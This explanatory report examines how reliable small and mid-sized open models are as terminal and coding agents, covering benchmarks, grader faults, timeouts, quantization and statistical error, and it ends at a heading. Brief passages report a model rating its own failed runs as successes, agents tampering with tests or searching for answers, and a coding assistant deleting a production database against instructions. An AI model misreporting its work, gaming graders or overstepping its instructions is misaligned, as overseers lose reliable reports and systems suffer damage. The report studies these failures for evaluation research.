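# Reliability of small and mid-sized open language models as system administration and coding agents

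## What is a terminal agent, and what would it mean for one to be reliable?

A terminal agent is a language model that operates a computer through typed commands. It issues a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, repeating this until it reports that the job is finished. People use such agents to install software, edit configuration files, repair services and fix code. The best-known agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, normally rely on very large models that run in data centers. An agent can also use an open model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Some open models are small enough to run on a laptop. How well the largest models do this work doesn't show whether models of that size can do it reliably without supervision.

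*Terminal Agents*, a survey by Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026), distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. The terminal carries text in and out, the shell interprets commands, and the runtime supplies the files, processes and permissions that commands act on. The survey counts a system as a terminal agent if the system makes progress mainly by running commands, the output of those commands shapes what it does later, and taking the terminal away would change its core behavior. A chatbot that writes a script for somebody to paste into a shell does not qualify. The survey also stresses that commands change a state that persists. A wrong permissions command changes who can open a payroll folder as soon as it runs, whereas a reader can ignore a wrong sentence in a chat.

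### One task, from the instruction to "done"

Suppose an administrator types this request: create a directory called /srv/reports in which all members of the group "finance" can edit one another's files, keep everyone else out, and change nothing else. It is an ordinary Linux chore, and researchers test agents on jobs much like it. *UProp* (2025), a study of uncertainty in multi-step agents, describes one from the test suite AgentBench: make all the files in a directory read-only, except for certain users. The account tasks in *AuthorityLens* (2026) specify an outcome and also what must survive it, for example adding an account to a group while preserving all of its earlier memberships. (That one has a trap in it. The usual Linux command drops the earlier memberships if one leaves out a single letter.)

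The harness, which is the software around the model, builds the user's request into a longer text called the prompt. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists what OpenAI's harness puts there: general instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may use, rules about which folders it may write to and when it must ask permission, the current directory and the type of shell, and finally the user's own words. The model's reply contains either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run something. A call to the Codex shell tool contains the command and can also set a working directory and a time limit. The model only produces text, so the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

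For the shared directory, the first call might check that the group exists. The next calls create the directory, assign it to the group and run `chmod 2770`, which gives full access to the owner and the group and none to anyone else. The leading 2 makes new files inherit the directory's group. A listing now shows `drwxrws---`, which looks right, and an agent could stop there and write a convincing report.

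Under a common Linux default, members can still only read one another's new files, because the files inherit the group but not the group's permission to write. The usual fix is to add a default access control list to the directory with `setfacl`, but a minimal system may not have that command. The harness then returns "command not found", and the model has to infer that it should install a package rather than send the same line again. A careful run ends with a test that creates a file as one member, edits it as another, and then deletes it.

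After that, the model sends a message with no tool call, stating that the directory is ready. In Codex, this message ends the loop and returns control to the user. Nothing in the loop tests whether the message is true. Bin and colleagues divide competence at a terminal into seven parts: composing correct commands, interpreting output, managing the runtime, keeping track of state, verifying progress, recovering from errors and controlling side effects. Even a small job like setting up the shared directory requires all seven.

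The prompt grows with every step because each query contains the whole history so far. Its length is limited by the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (word fragments). The model's output also counts toward this limit. A directory listing uses few tokens, but installation logs are long, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes. When the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction. The model then loses any detail that the shorter version omits, unless it looks the detail up again.

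Researchers call one attempt, from the instruction to the stop, a run, and the full record of its messages, commands and outputs a trajectory. A run usually takes place in a container, a disposable, sealed-off Linux system with its own files and processes. A grader, which is a set of tests hidden from the agent, then decides whether the run passed. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) says that Terminal-Bench, the standard benchmark for this kind of work, packages the grader with the instruction, the container and a reference solution. For the shared directory, a good grader would create a file as one finance member, edit it as a second, and try to open it as an outsider. A grader that only looked for `drwxrws---` would pass the unfinished job.

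### Small and mid-sized models

A model's size is its number of parameters, also called weights. At the usual 16 bits, each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 9 billion of them needs about 18 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which makes the model somewhat less accurate. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 4.5 gigabytes.

Dense models use every parameter for every token. Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 27 billion parameters and, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* (2026), a context window of 262,144 tokens. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters a token passes through are called active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B is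 named for its 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) covered its release in early December 2026.

A mixture-of-experts model needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, but the arithmetic for each token depends mostly on the active ones. According to an analysis of running costs by the research group Epoch AI, such a model runs more efficiently than a dense model with the same total parameter count, but less efficiently than one with the same active count. Raschka points out in an explainer that a model with 22 billion active parameters can also differ from a dense 22-billion model in its number of layers, attention dimensions and memory access patterns, so it would be a mistake to treat the active count as the model's "real" size.

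Even the total parameter count depends on what is included. Qwen's download page for the 35-billion model lists 57 billion parameters, probably because the figure in the name leaves out a large lookup table of text patterns. Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, a guide from a company that makes software for running models locally, lists the 8-bit version as a 62.3-gigabyte download, of which 40.5 gigabytes must sit in memory while the table stays on disk. The difference of about 22 gigabytes matches the 22 billion additional parameters at one byte each.

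The size tiers are conventions based on hardware. Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, define a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user. As of 2025, they were comfortable calling most models below 10 billion parameters small. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, a comparison of small and frontier models on terminal tasks, use the same cutoff and call the distinction "practical rather than architectural". By the same reasoning, a mid-sized model has about 10 to 130 billion total parameters and runs on a workstation or a single server. Constantin (2026), in *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*, reports that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which is near the top of that range, uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters for each token.

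The two tiers already overlap. Unsloth suggests a 4-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B for devices with 24 gigabytes of memory, an amount that high-end gaming cards have. The model is mid-sized by parameter count but could qualify as small by the consumer-device test.

Open models can also be large. GLM-5.2, the open model that Suvarna and colleagues use as their frontier example, has 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active. Open models' licenses also differ. The Apache 2.0 license on Qwen4-35B-A3B permits modification and commercial use, but ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* explains that other licenses carry commercial restrictions.

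### Why run one locally, and why leave it alone?

Suvarna and colleagues give the usual reasons for using small models at the terminal: low cost, quick responses, and the ability to work on devices with a poor connection or none. Privacy is another reason, because inference with a local model sends nothing off the machine. With a hosted model, each query sends the provider the conversation so far, including the output of commands. In system administration, that output consists of configuration files, logs, lists of accounts and occasionally a password. OpenAI offers customers an arrangement under which it does not retain their data, Bolin notes, but the text still has to leave the machine.

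*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, goes further and recommends small models as the default for most agent work, with larger ones reserved for the hardest cases, such as safety-critical judgment. This is reasonable for the systems the survey covers, where the model calls tools and fills in structured outputs along a fixed workflow. The argument is weaker for an agent with administrator rights and an open shell, because almost any command could be safety-critical and nothing marks in advance which ones are.

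How much this matters depends on supervision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that assist a person from agents that act alone. When an agent assists, somebody reviews its output before it takes effect. When it acts alone, its output is the final action, so every error becomes a failure. In the paper's example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If that agent ran twenty jobs overnight, on average two would be wrong, and nothing would indicate which ones.

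### Four questions about reliability

A reliable agent is one that someone can depend on to do a task, which takes more than being able to do it once. Suvarna and colleagues gave each of their models 32 attempts at every task, each in a fresh container. On the mlflow-register task, Qwen3.5-9B, a small dense model, succeeded once, while GLM-5.2 succeeded 29 times. Both models are capable of the task, but only GLM-5.2 is reliable enough to be worth using for it. Suvarna and colleagues chose this task as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often such gaps occur, but a success rate averaged over many tasks would hide the gap.

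Drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people, Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They argue that all four are independent of raw capability, so a weaker system can be highly reliable within its limits while a stronger one is unreliable. They measured 15 closed models on general-assistant and customer-service tasks, so their results do not transfer directly to small open models in a shell, but the same four dimensions apply.

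One test of reliability is whether the agent succeeds every time. This is slightly stricter than consistency, since an agent that always fails is also consistent. An administrator setting up a shared directory for each of thirty departments, for example, needs all thirty to be correct. Researchers therefore distinguish the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds from the chance that all of them do.

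A reliable terminal agent should withstand small changes that don't affect what the user wants. For example, the request might read "give finance a shared folder they can all edit", or `setfacl` might be missing on one server out of five. Rabanser and colleagues vary the wording of instructions, the format of tools and data, and the rate of technical faults.

A reliable agent should report when it has failed. If it stops and reports that it could not set the access list, somebody can finish the job. But when Suvarna and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the logs of its own 32 attempts at the task mlflow-register, it scored 31 of them as successes, though only one was. Asking models to predict their success in advance did not help much either. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both put their chance of success on another task, token-auth-websocket, at 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B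 in none.

Failures differ in how much harm they do. If the agent never creates /srv/reports, the finance department complains and somebody creates it by hand. If it gets past a permissions error by running `chmod -R 777 /srv`, the finance staff can edit one another's files, and every account on the machine can read, alter and delete everything else under /srv. Rabanser and colleagues cite a more severe, real case, in which the coding assistant of the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would make an agent look excellent even if it behaved well 99% of the time and did catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

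## How are these agents tested, and how far can a score be trusted?

Researchers test terminal agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic grading. The main score is usually pass@1, the average share of tasks an agent completes in a single attempt. It depends on the model, but also on the quality of the tests, the machine the agent worked on, and luck.

### One task taken apart

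In the Terminal-Bench task train-fasttext, the agent receives a folder of Yelp reviews and must build a text classifier with the fastText library. The model must be smaller than 150 megabytes, reach an accuracy of at least 0.62 on reviews the agent never sees, and be saved at /app/model.bin. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page from a company that runs benchmarks, reproduces the task's instruction.

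The container's image supplies the same software and data at the start of every run. The task's human author writes a reference solution, which shows that the task is possible and lets maintainers confirm that the hidden tests accept a correct answer. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also counts limits on time, memory and processor cores as part of the task, and compares them to those of a timed exam.

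The tests examine only the final state of the container. For train-fasttext, they check whether the model file exists, how large it is and how accurately it classifies the hidden reviews. Vals AI gives credit only if every test passes, so an accurate classifier that exceeds the size limit at 151 megabytes gets the same zero as an agent that produced no file.

Grading by outcome lets an agent complete a task in any way that works. *TerminalWorld* (Chu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' commands with those in human recordings of the same tasks and found a median overlap of only 21.4%, so a grader that required the human's commands would have rejected a lot of good work.

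A pass doesn't show what else the agent did. An agent that set up the shared finance directory with `chmod -R 777 /srv` would pass any test that only checked whether finance members could edit one another's files. The agent's final message doesn't affect the score either. In the runs that Buchanan and colleagues analyzed, agents that ran out of time were also graded, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs passed because the agent had finished the work but had not yet stopped. An agent that reports success on a job it failed scores zero, the same as one that admits failure.

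### The main benchmarks

| Benchmark | Tasks | Source of the tasks | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (November 2025) | 89 | Written by contributors | Faults in 28 tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (May 2026) | 89 | The same tasks, 28 of them repaired | Few tasks, so large sampling error |
| TBLite (February 2026) | 100 | Easier tasks for developing agents | Less like difficult real work |
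| TerminalWorld (2026) | 1,530, of which 200 manually reviewed | Recordings of real terminal sessions | A model wrote the tests |
| SWE-bench Verified (2024) | 500 | Past bug fixes in public Python projects | Leaked answers and overly strict tests |

Terminal-Bench covers scientific computing, software engineering, machine learning, security, system administration and data science, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*. Because system administration is only one of these areas, a model can do poorly at it and still get a good overall score.

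Version 2.1 is now nearly too easy for the strongest models. Vals AI lists a top score of 87.6% as of October 2026 and no longer runs the benchmark on new models. According to Snorkel AI, a data company that contributes to Terminal-Bench, version 3.0 came out in July 2026 with 74 new tasks, and version 4.0 followed in August with 66. Those versions are too hard for small models. GLM-5.2, the large open model from the mlflow-register comparison, passed only 5.1% of the tasks in version 3.0, according to the team behind Terminal-Bench. Most small models would presumably score close to zero, which wouldn't show which ones are better, so the older versions are still more useful for comparing them.

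TBLite addresses the same problem by being easier. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) cites it as a benchmark for iterating on terminal agents, published by the OpenThoughts-Agent team, Snorkel AI and Bespoke Labs. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3.5-9B scored 49.4% on TBLite and 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their training method raised the model's score by 16 points on TBLite and 9 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so TBLite seems to show improvement more clearly. However, part of the larger gain could come from how they chose which saved version of the trained model to report, since they picked the one that scored best on TBLite.

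Chu and colleagues built TerminalWorld because they think experts who write benchmark tasks tend to write puzzles. They started from 80,870 recordings that developers shared on the site asciinema. A language model turned each suitable recording into an instruction and a reference solution, and an agent rebuilt the machine and wrote the tests. The remaining 1,530 tasks use 1,280 different commands, 91% of which do not appear in Terminal-Bench. The best model passed 62.5% of the 200 reviewed tasks.

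Scores on TerminalWorld and Terminal-Bench had a correlation of only 0.20, where 1 is perfect agreement. Chu and colleagues conclude that the two benchmarks measure different abilities. That is plausible, but they tested eight frontier models, and scores from models of similar strength will correlate weakly even when two tests measure much the same thing. It is still unclear whether a small model that does well on Terminal-Bench would also do well on everyday terminal work.

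### Is SWE-bench Verified still a valid measure?

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an agent can fix bugs in public Python projects. The agent gets a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the bug is gone and the rest of the code still works. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench and kept 500.

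In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, faulty tests and leaked answers. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. Because the 138 problems were hard cases rather than a random sample, the 59.4% rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. The audit found faults in about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%.

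OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. It estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

OpenAI, which created SWE-bench Verified, no longer accepts it as a measure of frontier models, but academic researchers still use it. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), a paper from the same month as OpenAI's announcement, calls it the most widely used benchmark for agentic coding. OpenAI's objection has less force for smaller models. Faulty tests limit the highest possible score, which matters a great deal for a model at 81% but much less for Qwen3-32B, which solved about 24% in one of that paper's set-ups. Leaked answers are a problem for models of any size. SWE-bench Verified is still reasonable for comparing two set-ups of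 the same model, because any leak affects both, but it is weak evidence of how many real bugs a model could fix.

### Faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench

Version 2.0 of Terminal-Bench went through human review, automated auditing and attempts to cheat the tests before its release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Buchanan and colleagues then ran an audit in which language-model agents collected user reports, past runs and task files, proposed a diagnosis, and reran the reference solution. Human maintainers decided what to change and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks to produce version 2.1.

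The most common fault, found in 16 tasks, was a mismatch between the instruction and the tests. In the query-optimize task, for example, the agent had to make a database query faster, but the tests also required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, which the instruction did not mention.

Twelve tasks had drifted, meaning that something outside the benchmark had changed since its release. A task that downloads a package or reads a web page can break when the package or page changes, even if the agent and the instruction stay the same. The release announcement for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) puts the number of drifted tasks at nine. Eight tasks had the remaining fault, an unsuitable environment, which usually meant too little memory or time for a correct solution to finish reliably. Some tasks had more than one fault.

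The repairs changed the pass rates on some tasks by a large amount. Averaged over the agents tested, the rate rose from 5% to 80% on polyglot-c-py and from 0% to 53% on sam-cell-seg, because the old tests had rejected valid answers. Five tasks of this kind account for about 63% of all the change. On overfull-hbox the rate fell from 53% to 37%. A broken build had left the old tests with nothing to compare the output against, so they had accepted wrong answers.

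Across all 89 tasks, the changes raised the average agent's score by about four points. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points and leaderboard positions by up to three places. The overall order stayed much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.958 across 19 agents.

Small models gained almost nothing from the repairs in version 2.1, because most of the repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents fail even when the test is fair. Coverage, the share of tasks solved in at least one attempt, barely changed for the Qwen3.5 models, and the two weakest of the 19 agents lost a little accuracy. A small model's score on version 2.0 is therefore a reasonable guide to its score on 2.1, but a frontier model's 2.0 score can be much too low.

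The audit that found these 28 faults may have missed others. When people checked a sample of 34 tasks from another benchmark, they found defects that the same audit procedure had missed, including a wrong reference answer.

### Leaked answers, weak tests and cheating

Benchmark answers can end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench is especially exposed because its bugs and fixes come from public projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the SWE-bench Verified problems. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some problems. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini reproduced the corrected line of code. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, its reasoning mentioned that a later release of the Django software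 had added a parameter named `edit_only`. The tests required this parameter, but the problem statement did not require it.

None of the three was a small open model. Smaller models can probably memorize less, but many of them train on the same public code, so some contamination is likely. Terminal-Bench's tasks and reference solutions are also public, and version 4.0 dropped two tasks because solutions had become public. Ivison and colleagues searched their own training tasks for any run of 13 words or word fragments that also appears in Terminal-Bench or TBLite, and found none. That rules out word-for-word copying of that length in their data, but the search would miss a paraphrase and doesn't cover the data the original Qwen model was trained on.

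Weak tests are a separate problem, because they give credit for incomplete work. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the automated reviewers did so in only 4.1%. Tests written by a language model seem to be weak more often. Ivison and colleagues had a model write thousands of training tasks, and another model classified 76% of them as having tests too weak to enforce a correct solution.

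Chu and colleagues screened TerminalWorld's tests by running them in three situations: every test must pass after the reference solution, every test must fail when no work has been done, and at least one must fail after only part of the reference solution. This catches many tests that are too lenient, but it is less good at catching ones that are too strict, because the reference solution is the only correct answer it tries. Agents usually approach the tasks differently, so some failures on TerminalWorld could be valid work that the tests wrongly reject. Chu and colleagues also reviewed the 200 selected tasks by hand, which reduces this risk, but a reviewer can't anticipate every approach.

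An agent can also pass by tampering with the grading or looking up the answer. If the tests run in the container where the agent has been working, it can alter the files or programs they rely on. Terminal-Bench 2.1 was changed partly to resist such tricks, according to its page on Harbor, the framework that runs the benchmark. From version 3.0, the tests run in a separate container that receives only the agent's finished files, and reviewers have agents try to cheat on each new task before accepting it. The agents still have internet access, so the instructions tell them not to search for solutions, an approach the developers call "surprisingly effective". These precautions don't show how often small models cheat on the older versions.

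### The machine and the settings

A time limit can fail an agent that would have succeeded with more time. Of the 10,947 public leaderboard runs analyzed in *Terminal Bench 2.0* (simonw, 2026), nearly all of them with large models, 1,596 timed out. On the train-fasttext task, 83 of 123 attempts ran out of time and only 12 passed. Buchanan and colleagues found that timeouts ended more than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 and were the most common cause of failure among the weakest agents, including those built on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B.

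Buchanan and colleagues then extended the time limits by up to 32 times. Some apparent differences in ability turned out to be differences in speed. For example, GPT-5.4 mini had scored 30 points lower in one harness than in another, but the gap shrank to 5 points with more time. The small and mid-sized open models also solved many more tasks, but they leveled off below the stronger models. Short time limits therefore make these models look worse than they are, but explain only part of their gap with stronger models.

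The limit is set in clock time, so a model can time out because its hardware generates text slowly. Buchanan and colleagues ran the open models on a hosting company's servers. The same model is likely to time out more often on a laptop under the same limits. Version 4.0 mostly avoids this problem by allowing eight hours for every task.

Memory has a smaller effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* compares Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs when the recommended memory and processor allowance was a hard limit, and 0.5% when there was no limit. Removing the limit also raised the score by 6 points. Increases up to three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use approaches that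 had previously been impossible, such as installing a large set of Python packages where a lean solution would also have worked. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised scores by 1.5 points. Anthropic advises skepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

The speed of the sandbox, the service or machine that hosts the containers, affects the result. Ivison and colleagues noticed that Daytona, the commercial service Terminal-Bench's developers recommend, often installs software faster than their own machines, which leaves more of the time limit for the task. Their 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on version 2.0 with Daytona and 29.6% on version 2.1 with their own sandbox. The gap can't be attributed to the sandbox alone because the benchmark version also changed, but it shows why scores are hard to compare when they are reported without the sandbox and version.

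Sampling settings can matter more than any of these. A model picks each token from a set of weighted possibilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for code repair, on SWE-bench Verified. In their own minimal harness, it solved 31.4% of problems at temperature 1, the recommended setting, and 20.4% at temperature 0. Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter model, scored about 64% at both 0.2 and 0. An owner who sets the temperature to 0 to make a model predictable could lose a third of its successes. The runs still wouldn't be identical, because rounding and the grouping of requests on the graphics processor vary.

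### Does quantization lower the score?

Most people who run a model locally use a quantized copy, often at 4 bits per parameter, while published scores usually come from the 16-bit original. Few controlled experiments have tested how quantization affects agents.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four coding models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each agent could run its program up to five times before submitting an answer to a competition problem. None of the models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy at 4 bits, and the largest drop was about 3 points, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. But all the scores were below 14%, so a loss would be hard to detect. The models' behavior also changed. The 16-bit 7B model solved 17 problems without running its code and 10 after running it, while one 4-bit version solved 25, all after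 running its code.

In *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran simulated 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks and found the first point in each run where the 16-bit model would have acted differently. They replaced that one action with the 16-bit model's and let the 4-bit model continue. This changed the outcome in 15.5% to 20.9% of cases, but it turned successes into failures about as often as failures into successes. Substituting the action of a second 4-bit copy, made from slightly different calibration data, changed about as many outcomes. A 4-bit model's failure on a task the original completed is therefore weak evidence that lower precision caused the failure.

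Coarser compression hurt performance in some of their tests. In cases where the 3-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3-8B disagreed, letting the 16-bit version finish the run raised success by 18 points.

*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) summarizes a less reassuring result from Dong and colleagues. Across twelve agentic tasks, they found that 4-bit models lost only 1% to 3% on tool use and workflow generation, but 10% to 15% on real-world applications. Neither competition problems nor customer service involves administering a machine, so a 4-bit copy may not match the original model's published Terminal-Bench score.

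### Sampling error

Even with perfect tasks and identical machines, 89 tasks are a small sample. Suppose an agent attempts each one once and passes 30%. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the agent's true rate on tasks of this kind, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate and n is the number of tasks. Here that is √(0.3 × 0.7/89) = 0.049, or 4.9 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, about 9.5 points, in each direction, so the agent's true rate could plausibly be from 20% to 40%.

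Comparing two agents is harder because both scores have sampling error. If both are near 30% and only their totals are known, they must differ by about 13 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting a real difference between 30% and 35% four times out of five would take nearly 1,400 tasks.

Leaderboards can rank models on differences smaller than the standard error of a single run. On Vals AI's list for Terminal-Bench 2.1, Qwen3.8-27B ranks 42nd of 76 entries, with a score of 58.4%. The standard error of a single run at that score is 5.2 points, and every entry from 38th to 55th place scores within 5.2 points of Qwen3.8-27B.

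Repeating the runs removes part of the error. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, and each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A reported improvement of 2 or 3 points, based on one run of each agent, could therefore be entirely due to chance. On a benchmark of 89 tasks, the same randomness per task would change the score by more than twice as much.

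The rest of the error comes from the choice of tasks, and repeating the runs can't reduce it. If B is the variance in true pass rate between tasks, W the average variance from luck within a task, n the number of tasks, and K the number of runs per task, the standard error is √((B + W/K)/n). For a single run, B + W equals p(1 − p). DeepSWE-preview's scores in one harness had a standard deviation of 1.5 points around a mean of 34.4%, which implies that W was about half of B + W. With the same split, five runs of the 30% agent would lower its standard error from 4.9 points to 3.8, and more runs could never get it below 3.4. Anyone interested only in those 89 tasks can ignore B, in which case five runs reduce the error from 3.4 points to 1.5.

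Published margins of error often include only the variation between repeated runs. Ivison and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-9B scored 20.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 over three runs, with a standard error of 1.7 points. Even if all 267 attempts had been at separate tasks, the standard error would have been 2.5 points, so their figure can't include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. It indicates how much the score might change if they repeated the test, but not how well the model would do on other people's tasks.

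A paired comparison can detect smaller differences from the same runs. Both agents attempt the same tasks, and only the tasks where their results differ are counted, since a task that both pass or both fail can't show which is better. Suppose one agent passes 27 of the 89 tasks and another passes 36. From the totals alone, the difference is not significant (p is about 0.16, where p is now the probability of a gap at least this large if the agents were equally good). But if the second agent passed 11 tasks that the first failed, and failed only 2 that the first passed, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A split of 24 to 15 would give the same totals but would not be significant. Pairing therefore helps most when two agents succeed on largely the same tasks, as two versions of one model usually do.

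Mehboob and colleagues used this method to study quantization. The 3-point drop in their 32-billion-parameter model would be unremarkable from the totals alone, but the paired test gave p = 0.027 for one of the two 4-bit versions. However, they made eight such comparisons, and eight independent tests have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when nothing has changed. Correcting for this raised p to 0.21.

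## How many tasks do small and mid-sized open models complete?

As of October 2026, the best frontier system completes 87.4% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and the strongest small model completes 28.8%, according to Suvarna and colleagues. They cite the benchmark's leaderboard and Ivison and colleagues, who trained Qwen3.5-9B on terminal tasks to produce Tmax-9B.

Differences in set-up explain little of the 59-point gap between the two figures. When Suvarna and colleagues ran three models themselves in a single harness, Tmax-9B completed an average of 31.5% of tasks, the original Qwen3.5-9B 21.6%, and GLM-5.2 62.3%. GLM-5.2 completed about twice as many tasks as Tmax-9B, even though it trails the leading models by a wide margin. Buchanan and colleagues found that longer time limits would close only part of the gap.

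### Mid-sized models on version 2.1

Mid-sized models fall between those two figures, but exactly where depends on who ran the test. Alibaba's Qwen team, its developer, reports 73.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, while Vals AI measured 58.4%. The model is halfway between the strongest small model and the best frontier system by Vals AI's score, and three-quarters of the way up by Qwen's.

| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Score on version 2.1 | Harness | Tested by | Date |
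|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B / 27B | 73.0% | Terminus | Qwen | August 2026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B / 27B | 63.4% | Terminus | Qwen | August 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27B / 27B | 58.4% | Terminus 2 | Vals AI | October 2026 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 128B / 128B | 39.0% | Terminus 2 | Vals AI | October 2026 |
| Tmax-9B | 9B / 9B | 31.5% | vanillux2agent | Suvarna and colleagues | October 2026 |
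| Laguna XS.2 | 33B / 3B | 25.8% | Terminus 2 | Vals AI | October 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9B / 9B | 21.6% | vanillux2agent | Suvarna and colleagues | October 2026 |

The developers of Terminal-Bench built the Terminus 2 harness, while Ivison and colleagues designed vanillux2agent for small models. A small model's score can drop several points when the harness changes, so Tmax-9B might no longer outscore Poolside's coding model Laguna XS.2 if both used Terminus 2.

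In mid-2026, the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard listed 13 systems, none of which used a small or mid-sized model, so it can't be used to tell how many tasks such models complete.

### Why is Qwen's score so much higher than Vals AI's?

The two scores for Qwen3.8-27B differ by 14.6 points, which is too much to be chance, because two single runs of the same agent on the same 89 tasks would rarely differ by more than about 10 points.

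Vals AI's testing seems sound. The official leaderboard has Terminus 2 scores for five of the frontier models that Vals AI tested, and all five are within 3 points of Vals AI's scores. For Claude Fable 5, the two scores are 80.4% and 80.5%. Qwen also got a higher score than Vals AI did for another Qwen model, Qwen3.7-Plus (64.0% versus 52.8%).

Time limits are a likely cause. Vals AI applies the benchmark's own limits. Qwen does not state its limit for Terminal-Bench, but it allowed eight hours per task on its in-house coding benchmark. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently, describes the model on its page *Qwen3.8 27B* as "notably slow per task and very verbose". Models like this benefit most from a longer limit.

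Vals AI's earlier runs on version 2.0 partly support this explanation. Qwen3.6-27B took an average of 33 minutes per task, longer than any of the other 66 entries, and scored 14 points below the figure in circulation for it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took 8 minutes, and its two published scores are almost identical. But the two scores for Google's Gemma 4 31B are only 4 points apart, even though it took roughly 15 minutes on version 2.0, about as long as Qwen3.8-27B took on 2.1. So time is probably not the whole explanation. The sampling settings, the machine or the hosting company's copy of the model could also contribute.

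If time is the main cause of the difference, Vals AI's score is the better guide for urgent jobs, such as getting a server back up, while a job that can run all night might come closer to Qwen's score.

Neither score necessarily applies to the copy an owner would run at home. *Bring Agentic Coding On-Device with Foundry Local* (Meswani, 2026), a Microsoft blog post, cites Qwen's 73.0% as evidence of the model's ability, but the product it describes runs the model at 4 bits, which reduces it to about 18 gigabytes. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, that leaves room for a context window of up to 64,000 tokens, while Qwen used 256,000 for several of its coding tests.

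The scores that model makers publish are still useful for comparing models that the same team tested in the same way. Qwen3.8-27B beats Qwen3.7-Plus by 9 points in Qwen's tests and by 6 points in Vals AI's.

### Scores on version 2.0

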